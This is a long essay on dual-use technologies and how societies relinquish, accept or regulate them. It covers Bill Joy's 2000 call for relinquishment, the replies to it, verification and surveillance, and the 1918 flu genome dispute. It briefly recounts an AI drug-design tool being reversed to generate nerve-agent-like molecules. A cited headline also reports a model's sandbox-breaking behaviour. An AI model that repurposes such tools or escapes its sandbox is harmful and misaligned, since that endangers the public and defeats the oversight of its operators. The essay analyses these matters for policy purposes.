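# Relinquish, accept or regulate: dangerous dual-use technologies and the pull toward surveillance

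## What dual-use technology is and the three ways a society can respond

Dual-use technology is technology whose knowledge, materials or tools serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, some drugs that can help treat Alzheimer's disease act on the same molecular target as the nerve agent VX, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Researchers at a drug-discovery company had used an AI program to look for such drugs, and then asked it for substances similar to VX. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, explains that the program normally penalised molecules for predicted toxicity and that the researchers had it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new structures with higher predicted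 toxicity. The experiment showed how easily a medical tool can be turned to harmful use, but nobody synthesised any of the candidates, so it did not establish whether the new molecules would be as poisonous as predicted.

Knowledge of this kind is also easy to copy. A government can guard a stock of nerve agent and count the canisters, but a design program or a published method can be copied for almost nothing and stays in circulation even if its author regrets releasing it. Any decision a society makes about such a technology is partly a decision about what people may know and send to one another.

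### Two senses of the term

In trade law, "dual-use" describes items that can be used for both civil and military purposes. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises the European Union's definition, which includes software and technology. Navigation equipment is on the EU's list because a unit that keeps an airliner on course can also guide a missile.

Biologists and AI developers more often use "dual-use" to mean having both beneficial and harmful uses. The US National Academies' *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) gives the civil and military sense as the general one, then defines the term more narrowly for the life sciences, as research with a legitimate scientific purpose whose results somebody may misuse to threaten public health or national security. The skill of finding flaws in software is dual-use in the same way. Engineers at Mozilla have worked with the AI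 company Anthropic to find bugs in the Firefox browser before attackers do, and an attacker with the same skill would learn where to break in. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of a single underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology; organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in the company's own test, Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities.

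The two senses only partly overlap. An army's military use of civilian radios may be lawful, and a thief who exploits a browser flaw does harm without any military purpose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies both senses to AI. Arguments about what to give up and whom to watch concern harm, so they use the wider sense.

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, also describes a shift in security policy from dual-use technologies to dual-use research, citing as an example an influential 2004 American report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Earlier policy had relied on export controls and on legal duties for researchers who handled listed pathogens and toxins. The shift makes control harder because customs officers can stop a crate at the border but have no comparable way to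 stop an idea published in a journal.

Read loosely, the wider sense would cover nearly all knowledge, since almost anything has some bad use. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) set a threshold in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. He wrote that a dual-use problem arises when someone is considering a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, the knowledge has both morally desirable and morally undesirable uses, and the risk of undesirable use is high enough that it is unclear whether going ahead is permissible. The condition about risk excludes most of science. Because of it, two people who agree entirely about the chemistry can still disagree about whether there is a dual-use problem.

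### Relinquishment, acceptance and regulation

Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it. In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for relinquishing the technologies he thought most dangerous. Acceptance means letting a technology develop without collective control and living with the results. Regulation means allowing a technology under enforceable rules about who may do what. Dale Carrico contrasted relinquishment with "resignation" in an April 2004 column, which Carrico reposted as *Technology and Terror* (2006), and argued for regulation between the two. "Resignation" is a critic's word for acceptance, and few people who hold that position would choose it.

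The best reason to relinquish a technology is that some harms leave no chance to learn from them. Nobody can steal or leak a weapon that nobody has worked out how to make, so safety does not depend on the good behaviour of everyone who might otherwise have it. Carrico, who opposes relinquishment, grants that people would have to attempt it, whatever the obstacles, if it were the best or only hope of survival. The usual objection is that no one can enforce a ban, so the work moves to the least scrupulous people and the least regulated places. Carrico agrees but warns against taking this too far, since laws against murder do not prevent every murder and nobody proposes to repeal them. That comparison is weaker when a single violation could be catastrophic. A legal system survives some murders, but if one breach could start a pandemic, a ban that stops nine groups in ten reduces the danger without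 removing it. Carrico gives more weight to the benefits a ban would forgo, from medicines to renewable energy, than to the problem of enforcement.

Acceptance keeps those benefits and creates no controlling authority whose powers someone could later abuse. Its defenders add that a science strong enough to produce a threat is usually strong enough to produce the defence, a view Carrico attributes to the libertarian writer Ronald Bailey. Carrico replies that strong science itself depends on steady funding, stable institutions and rigorous oversight, most of which look like the regulation that libertarians reject. Nor can anyone promise that the defence will arrive in time, and the people best placed to slow down have little reason to, because a developer who holds back bears the whole loss but shares the added safety with everyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article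 on forty years of managing such risks, observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be foreseen, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be unforeseen, delayed and collective.

Regulation is meant to keep most of a technology's benefits while restricting only the dangerous part. Regulators have to know which part that is, but in research the same experiment may be both beneficial and dangerous. The National Academies' *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) notes that even the research with the greatest potential for misuse may offer significant benefits. International rules also come slowly. Kühn (2019), in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, counts almost a quarter of a century before states agreed on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and almost fifty years between the first long-range rocket launches and the Missile Technology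 Control Regime, an arrangement among states to limit missile exports. Kühn takes some comfort from this because rules have always lagged, and considers the loss of political interest in arms control the greater obstacle now. The same figures support a gloomier reading, since a technology that people can copy may spread around the world in far less than twenty-five years.

Actual policies mix the three responses. A moratorium is temporary relinquishment, meant to last until stated conditions are met. Under a treaty, states can give up a weapon while still allowing licensed research on the science behind it.

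### The Collingridge dilemma

There may be no good time for any of these responses. The British scholar David Collingridge set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still steer a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Later they know the effects, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

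The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee because it changes quickly, and many of them appear only after firms have built it into products and people have rearranged their habits around it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, society later loses control because those firms and people now have an interest in keeping things as they are. For example, governments started to clean up motor cars only after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road.

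The dilemma affects all three responses. Relinquishment does the most good before anyone has the technology, but that is also when the case for it relies most on conjecture. Regulators who wait for evidence then face an industry with customers and lobbyists. A society that puts off the decision accepts the technology in the meantime. When a technology can be copied, late control is even harder than Collingridge's phrase suggests. Car makers could fit cleaner engines to next year's models, but no government can change the copies of a method that thousands of people have already downloaded.

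Collingridge's own wording allows that control is sometimes possible. He calls it "difficult, and not rarely impossible" in the fuller quotation given in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, which then argues that the problem is not a true dilemma. The historical record is also evidence against the most extreme version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many environmental and safety risks well, and that the successes have features in common. In some, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with a new engine that emits a known pollutant. In others, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment, so engineers could build in layers of precaution without understanding every way it might fail.

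Control has worked less well where the harm depends mainly on what users choose to do. Rules aimed at the technology restrict harmless users along with dangerous ones, while rules aimed at conduct must be enforced in many places and are more likely to infringe on liberty. The article suggests the history of firearms control as a comparison. Much dual-use technology is of this kind because, by definition, some people can use it for good and others for harm.

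Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, and preventing any one system from becoming too entrenched to change. A system of many small units, for instance, is easier to change than one made of a few very large units. This is good advice when errors appear gradually and people can correct them, but it helps less against a harm that arrives all at once.

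### Verification, chokepoints and surveillance

A ban or rule does little unless someone checks whether people obey it. Methods of checking differ in whom they cover, who does the watching, and whether the people being watched agreed to it.

Verification means checking that a party which promised to refrain is keeping its promise. A report by a panel of government experts (United Nations, 2007) described it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The party being checked is usually a state, and the checking is done by the other parties to the agreement or by an organisation acting at their request. The sixteen principles of verification that a United Nations commission adopted in 1988 require the "explicit consent of the parties". Under these principles, each party also undertakes not to obstruct the agreed methods or conceal things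 from them, and inspectors may ask for access only to determine compliance. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's institute for disarmament research, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear agreements with their own satellites and remote sensors, and eventually also through data exchanges and on-site inspections. Each then decided for itself whether the other was complying.

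This method is harder to apply to dual-use technology. An inspector can count missiles, but a fermenter that makes vaccine looks much like one that makes a weapon. The 2007 panel acknowledged that violations involving dual-use items may go undetected or be impossible to confirm. It also noted that some states have serious trouble controlling individuals and private groups on their territory. A government can therefore keep its promise in good faith while someone in a rented laboratory does the prohibited work.

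A chokepoint is a scarce supplier, material or facility that a dangerous activity must pass through, so authorities can watch it instead of watching everyone. Under EU export control, for example, a firm that wants a licence to export a listed item must tell the national authority who the end-user is, where the item is going and what it is for, and must keep detailed records for five years. The authority watches the firms in the trade and, through them, their customers. A firm that chooses to export these items consents to the paperwork, but a buyer who dislikes appearing in the firm's records can only go elsewhere. If another supplier asks no questions, or if the item is a file that anyone can send, the chokepoint stops almost nobody who means harm.

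Surveillance means watching people or their communications in bulk, when most of those people are suspected of nothing. The watcher is usually a state, but sometimes a company working for the state or for itself. The people watched have made no promise and entered no special trade, and often nobody has told them they are being watched. A police inquiry into a named suspect differs because it starts from a reason to suspect that person. Surveillance is attractive because it needs neither a treaty partner nor a scarce ingredient, so in principle it can find the lone individual whom inspectors and licensing officers miss. It also has no obvious stopping point, and its tools can serve other purposes. EU dual-use rules cover cybersurveillance equipment, and exporters need authorisation for items that buyers are likely to use for internal repression.

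Whether monitoring a chokepoint amounts to surveillance depends on who passes through it. A telephone exchange is a single facility, but monitoring every call in it means watching a whole town. A supplier of rare pathogens may have a few hundred customers, nearly all of them laboratories that expect questions. The two cases differ in how many of the people being watched have come near the dangerous activity, and in whether they could have stayed away. Describing a programme as monitoring a supplier therefore doesn't establish whether it amounts to surveillance.

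### Four questions for every case

Cases as different as biological weapons and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can be compared by asking the same questions about each. Did people give up a whole field, a single application, a few years, or nothing? Whom did they monitor, and had those people or states agreed to it? What did the monitoring achieve? Evidence on this is often thin because the absence of a catastrophe could be due to good management or luck, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges about past scares over hazardous research. How much money did the response require, what research did it prevent, and how much privacy did it take from people whom nobody had reason to suspect?

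## Bill Joy's call to relinquish in 2000 and the replies

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and the Java programming language, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He traces his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines and gave him part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy felt sure the book understated the dangers. Kurzweil became one of his main opponents, although they agreed about most of the facts.

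### The argument for limiting knowledge

Joy's fears centred on genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. Products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, a single engineered germ or microscopic robot could become billions without further help from its maker. Joy feared that genetics could produce a manufactured plague. He feared that nanotechnology could produce the assembler, a hypothetical machine that would build objects molecule by molecule and might also build more assemblers. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book popularised the idea, had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that nanotechnologists call grey goo. Joy also feared that robotics could produce intelligent machines able to make evolved copies of themselves and displace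 humanity.

Joy argued that GNR technologies would give individuals and small groups a destructive power that only states had held. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. GNR technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR technologies for profit, so no single authority could order a halt.

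Joy considered ways to live with the danger but rejected them. Some people proposed leaving Earth, but most of humanity would stay behind, and the settlers might take the problem with them, since the usual plan for settling the galaxy relied on probes that copy themselves. Others proposed defensive shields. Joy compared these to the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had called nonsense as a protection for the whole country. Drexler had suggested an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines, but Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the only realistic choice was to limit development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit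 of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's argument by elimination is weak because it barely considers regulation, which appears only in a footnote about a paper by David Forrest. Forrest had observed that no developer could pay for a destroyed biosphere, so making developers liable for the harm they cause would in theory stop all work on nanotechnology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he called "not a comforting thought". His case against shields is also weak in biology. A vaccine or a quick diagnostic test does not threaten the biosphere, and Joy gives no reason why a defence against an engineered virus must be as dangerous as the virus.

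The essay is vague about what people should give up. Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" but named no experiment that should stop. He approved of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, if its developers took proper care. Most of his critics thought he meant whole fields, which goes further than what he wrote. But a limit on knowledge restricts research at an earlier stage than a ban on a device, because researchers seldom know in advance which findings will prove dangerous.

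### Joy's precedents and the Baruch Plan

Joy drew his main warning from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Its scientists had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists suggested stopping, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work, argued for continuing. Joy thought the work more likely continued because of momentum than because of Oppenheimer's arguments, since the first test was only weeks away. The physicists went ahead with that test after calculating a three-in-a-million chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere. If a programme is this hard to stop when it is close to success, relinquishment has to come early.

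After the war Oppenheimer worked on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that nations hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The agency would have controlled the dangerous stages, starting with the uranium mines, and left safer uses to national governments. In June 1946 President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, took a revised version to the United Nations, adding sanctions that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls later, and the United Nations never adopted the plan. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the sanctions doomed the plan but Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused it anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

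Joy saw the Baruch Plan as a lost opportunity, but its failure also counts against his proposal. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, uranium was a natural chokepoint, and Hiroshima had been destroyed less than a year earlier, yet governments still could not agree. Joy wanted an agreement that would cover far more people and deal with technologies that had no such chokepoint.

Joy took hope from the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, which he called "a shining example of relinquishment". In his account, the United States saw that these weapons took enormous effort to invent but were easy to copy, so the inventor would be arming its enemies. He also cited the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons. In all these cases, however, governments gave up weapons but continued to support microbiology and industrial chemistry, so the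 precedents better support giving up a particular use of knowledge than limiting the knowledge itself.

### What verification would require

Joy considered verification difficult but possible, and pointed to the work already done for arms treaties. He argued that it becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. He wrote that nuclear technology in 1945 had separated reasonably well into civil and military uses, and that monitors could detect weapons tests and measure radioactivity. But he conceded that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". By Joy's rule, verifying that people had given them up would be very hard.

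Joy concluded that enforcing relinquishment would need a regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". Checks would have to take place online as well as in laboratories and factories. He expected strong resistance to "this loss of privacy and freedom of action", and wrote of the loss as certain. He suggested new protection for companies' intellectual property to make openness acceptable to them, but proposed no comparable protection for private individuals. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice.

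Joy's chosen model, the biological weapons treaty, was a poor one because it had no inspectors in 2000. The deeper problem is that if, as Joy argued, knowledge and ordinary equipment are enough to cause mass destruction, inspectors have to look wherever people have both, including universities, small companies and private homes. Checking on everyone there is surveillance, although Joy did not use the word. If dangerous work still needs rare materials or large teams, inspectors can look for those, but then the new technologies are more like the old weapons than Joy claimed.

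One early reader drew the same conclusion. In Salon's *Are we doomed yet*, a writer of the computer game Deus Ex accepted that the dangers Joy described were real and compared his proposed regime to a 1999 proposal to expand the role of the CIA and "reconfigure some aspects of democracy". The essay also describes an attempt to limit knowledge that posed a much smaller threat. American film studios sued a hacker magazine for publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, and the court forbade the magazine even to link to other sites that offered it, but the program kept spreading. A ban on a dangerous genome would have more public support than a ban on copying films, but a file containing the genome would be just as easy to send.

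### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real, and said that he often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. But he objected to Joy's remedy. Biotechnology had already produced better AIDS treatments and human insulin, and he asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that research had stopped because somebody might misuse it. To show how closely benefits and dangers are connected, he quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski had argued that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich industrial society, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil agreed that they are connected, but thought the benefits were far greater than the dangers, while Kaczynski wanted to discard all technology.

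He made the usual objection that a ban drives work underground, and added that "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would then have a monopoly on the expertise. This is his best argument, because defence depends on people who understand the threat. If every law-abiding virologist changed profession, nobody would be left to recognise an engineered virus or design a vaccine. The argument is weaker against bans that leave the surrounding science alone. It also assumes that secret work would go on "unimpeded", but people in hiding have trouble recruiting colleagues, buying equipment and learning from published results.

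Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs while the wider field continues. His main example came from the guidelines of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute dates its guidelines to a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Drexler and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle took part. Under a draft from June 2000, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Merkle had also proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which replicating machines would carry no instructions of their own and would have to receive them from a secure central server. Copying would stop if the operators switched off the server.

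This proposal is in some tension with the passage from Kaczynski, because if nobody can separate the good parts of technology from the bad, nobody can relinquish only the bad designs. Kurzweil needs a weaker claim, that the good and bad are inseparable at the level of whole fields but not always at the level of individual designs. This is plausible for nanotechnology, where an engineer could choose a machine that depends on a server for its instructions. Kurzweil admitted that this broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because organisms carry their own instructions. His safeguard therefore did not cover engineered germs, the danger he expected first. The guidelines were also easy to accept, since nobody could build the machines they ruled out.

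Kurzweil offered the computer virus as evidence that defences can keep up. People had feared that this new kind of self-replicator would destroy computer networks, but programmers responded with defences that mostly worked. He estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this strengthened his case, because people release them more freely and society reacts fairly calmly, whereas it would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator.

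Joy used the same example for the opposite purpose. In a talk at Harvard in May 2000, reported by The Harvard Crimson, he warned that somebody might soon distribute a self-propagating bomb as easily as somebody had just distributed the "I Love You" computer virus. The comparison favours Joy in one important respect, because programmers learned to stop computer viruses by suffering thousands of them, and users can restore damaged machines from backups. Learning to stop pandemics that way would mean many deaths. Kurzweil's figure is also an average over many small attacks, so it is a poor guide to the worst one. He was right that a deadlier threat would attract more effort, but the effort has to come before the first serious release.

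### Opposition to any pause

The philosopher Max More thought relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he observed that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw no chance of six billion people agreeing to give up technologies that promised wealth, medicine and military power. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave everyone else with the weapons. More welcomed fine-grained relinquishment by those willing to practise it, but he expected others to refuse, so he wanted open societies to speed up their research and develop defences first.

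The nuclear comparison is weaker evidence against controls than More suggests. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nine states have nuclear weapons and many others that could have built them have not, so imperfect controls may still have prevented much proliferation. Speeding up research is also a problem when results are easy to copy, because an open society that publishes its advances gives them to its enemies too. It gains safety only if the knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, which More simply assumed. He also called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, so he did not discuss the field where an attacker's advantage was easiest to imagine.

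More's ethical argument is stronger. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is the safe bet because it requires little and might avert an infinite loss. He said Joy had made relinquishment look like a small sacrifice. Billions of people were suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and More described ordinary ageing and death as an extinction of humanity that happens one person at a time. The complaint is fair, because Joy's essay spends far more space on the dangers than on the people who might be cured. More also wrote that he would value the unrestricted search for knowledge even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival. A person may choose that risk for himself, but research that could cause a pandemic exposes people who never agreed to it, and extinction would also end the search for knowledge.

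### Whether anyone could foresee the danger

Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anyone could know enough to choose what to relinquish. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He reasoned that if people cannot settle that question after decades of driving, they cannot decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He also denied that faster chips would necessarily lead to smarter machines, let alone machines that copy themselves.

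This is the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, and it is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. But it does not show that going ahead is wiser, because someone who cannot foresee the harm cannot rule it out either. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a debate over whether the effects of technology are predictable at all, Kurzweil argued that nobody needs to anticipate every use of biotechnology to see the danger when every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen. Judging an engineered plague may require considering only one effect, rather than balancing thousands as with cars.

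Dertouzos also held that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer Joy. Suppose that *N* people have access to a technology, a share *p* of them would use it to kill, and each of those could kill *k* people. The expected number of deaths is then *N* × *p* × *k*. Joy feared that *N* and *k* would both grow, which would increase the number of deaths even if *p* stayed the same, as Dertouzos argued it does.

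The writers George Gilder and Richard Vigilante went further and argued that the dangers were not feasible. Their case was strong for nanotechnology in 2000. Simulations had shown that tiny machines were possible in theory, but no one had described in detail how to build them. Joy's scientific evidence for spontaneous replication was a chain of 32 amino acids that helps to form copies of itself, which is very far from a robot species. Their objection fails in biology because germs already replicate, and an attacker would only have to modify one. Gilder later accepted part of the problem. According to Foresight Institute's *Defenses against dangerous technologies*, a notice of a 2002 magazine article, he agreed with Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that dangerous new technologies would require smarter defences.

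### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both worked with Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought that Joy had left people out of his account. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they recalled the 1950s forecast of a small nuclear plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had since drastically slowed the nuclear industry. In *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they added that experts in 1974 were still predicting some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 existed by then. Genetically modified food had just met similar resistance. The company that licensed StarLink, an engineered maize, earned less than $1 million from the licences and faced costs of hundreds of millions after the maize turned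 up in other grain.

These examples show that a technology's future depends on more than its technical potential, but they are less reassuring about deliberate attacks. A power company needs permits, investors and customers, and a seed company needs farmers who will buy, so society has chances to refuse them, but someone making a weapon in secret needs no customers. Much of the resistance to nuclear power also came after serious accidents, and Joy argued that some first accidents might be too large to learn from.

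Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing copies itself in isolation, because every replicator depends on its surroundings. Early artificial replicators would be fragile and would work only in carefully controlled conditions, so their makers could stop them by changing those conditions. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and human hosts can organise against it through hygiene, quarantine and public health laws. The argument is convincing for machines but weaker for germs, since a virus that eventually dies out may kill millions first, and the people organising the response can be infected too.

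Brown and Duguid praised Joy for raising the alarm, and they wanted new institutions as inventive as those that Americans had created around 1900 and after 1945. But they feared that people would overreact to Joy as they had to the economist Thomas Malthus, and would come to see civil liberties as "an expendable luxury". Malthus had extrapolated that the world's population would be 256 times larger by 2000. It grew about sixfold, but his calculation helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

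### More watching from both sides

Kurzweil listed four protections besides fine-grained relinquishment: professional ethics, oversight by regulators, defensive technologies resembling an immune system, and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He noted that intelligence agencies already used automatic word-spotting to monitor a substantial flow of telephone calls. He acknowledged that surveillance conflicted with privacy, mentioning the disputes over Carnivore, the FBI's email-monitoring system, and over "trap doors" that would give the police access to encrypted messages. He called balancing the two one of many profound challenges and did not say how to do it. Dertouzos rejected Kurzweil's forecasts but accepted the same list, including surveillance, as partial remedies.

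Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about how much technology to give up, but both expected the authorities to watch people more closely. Kurzweil's version may intrude on more people. Joy wanted to check that laboratories, companies and researchers were complying with relinquishment. Kurzweil would have permitted most research, and his example of surveillance was a system that monitors telephone calls in bulk, most of which have nothing to do with biology or nanotechnology. The more permissive policy has its own reason for surveillance, because a society that leaves a dangerous technology widely available has to find the few people who would misuse it.

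Joy later became more critical of government monitoring. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview with Reiss (2003), he stood by everything in the essay but worried about a police state that took away civil liberties in the name of protection from terrorists. He said that centralised schemes such as Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data, "don't work". He wanted scientists to police themselves. When Reiss asked what would make them accept this, Joy answered, "Catastrophe." Self-policing is much less intrusive than the regime he had described in 2000, but it reaches only people who belong to a scientific community and care about their standing in it, and the lone attacker described in the essay might do neither.

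Brown and Duguid also relied on colleagues watching one another. Laboratories compete and collaborate, they wrote, so their members are "looking over each other's shoulders all the time", and investigators could trace a release to its source. The Salon essay went further and drew on the science-fiction writer David Brin, who imagined two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other every citizen can, so the public also watches the police. The Salon writer preferred the second if surveillance had to come. It would make abuse by officials harder to hide, but people would lose privacy to their neighbours as well, and street cameras would still not show what someone was growing in a flask indoors.

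### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 scientists from federal and university laboratories announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The US health department placed the virus's full genome in GenBank, a public online database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) records that Kurzweil quickly demanded its removal. Later that month he and Joy protested together in the New York Times.

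Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They considered it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because a bomb maker still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. They wrote that building the virus from scratch would be difficult, but that modifying an ordinary flu virus with the eight published genes would be easier. They estimated that an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million people, and a highly contagious, deadly virus tens of millions or more.

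Supporters of publication answered that the sequence would help scientists everywhere to detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought that journals could provide most of this benefit more safely. A paper could describe an insight, such as a mutation that partly explained why the virus was so deadly, without printing the whole genome, and scientists who gave suitable security assurances could receive the rest. This would have made access to the sequence a chokepoint, but it would also have excluded researchers who might have noticed something the approved group missed. Kurzweil and Joy admitted that withdrawing the published genome would be like trying to get horses back into a barn, so by the time their article appeared the argument was largely about future cases.

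Kurzweil and Joy had each moved towards the other's position. Kurzweil had previously applied fine-grained relinquishment to self-replicating machines, and now applied it to a piece of scientific information, which was closer to Joy's original proposal. Joy no longer spoke of limiting whole areas of knowledge and objected to the release of one genome. He also joined Kurzweil in calling for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological threats, although in 2000 he had dismissed shields against genetic engineering as unachievable or too dangerous. They agreed that scientific organisations should draw up international rules, but left open what role governments should have.

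The reconstruction supports only part of Joy's original argument. It showed that scientists could recreate a deadly historic virus from its genetic information, but doing so took professionals a decade of difficult research, so knowledge alone was not yet enough for an amateur. After twenty-one years, no attack with a virus made from the published sequence is publicly known, which is some evidence that the immediate danger was smaller than the article implied. It is weaker evidence about the danger from people with better tools.

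### The forecasts in 2026

In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough leading to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". It had not come by 2020, and nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by December 2026. Kurzweil had reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replicating machines would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner. The decade has a few years left, but no working machine exists yet.

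In 2004 Drexler changed the debate about grey goo by arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. He also argued that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, but that nobody could build them with the tools then available. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, still thought it worth analysing the risk that nanorobots could consume the natural environment. If Drexler was right, engineers could give up free-living replicators and lose little of value, which is the kind of trade-off Kurzweil had proposed.

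Kurzweil's view seems to have changed little. In a 2020 introduction to the influenza article, he called the issue as important as ever and wrote that people need to "police the power" that comes with accelerating technology. His website carries the 2000 reply to Joy under the title *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), with the date 1 January 2024. He still expects a great deal from nanobots. A review of one of his more recent books, in Diplomatic Courier, criticises him for moving from today's limited brain implants straight to nanobots that map the brain, without explaining the steps between. Brown and Duguid made the same complaint about futurists in 2000, accusing them of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million".

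Joy's forecast about intelligent robots has held up better. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every eighteen months, and he thought this would make an intelligent robot possible. He was wrong about one of the means, circuits made from single molecules, which he expected to become enormously lucrative within the decade. The industry kept improving silicon chips instead. Even so, AI programs now converse fluently, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Brown and Duguid had written that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, which is no longer true, at least for language.

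Joy called the next step, from an intelligent robot to a robot species, a small one, but it has not happened. To copy itself in 2026, a robot would need chips, motors, batteries and the factories that make them, so it would depend on the surrounding economy much as Brown and Duguid said. But anyone who has an AI program's file can copy it and, with powerful enough computers, run it.

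## The renunciation of biological weapons

Joy's "shining example of relinquishment" was the United States' decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons. It is a good test of his proposal because a government gave up weapons it already had. A worldwide treaty followed, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

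### The American decision of 1969

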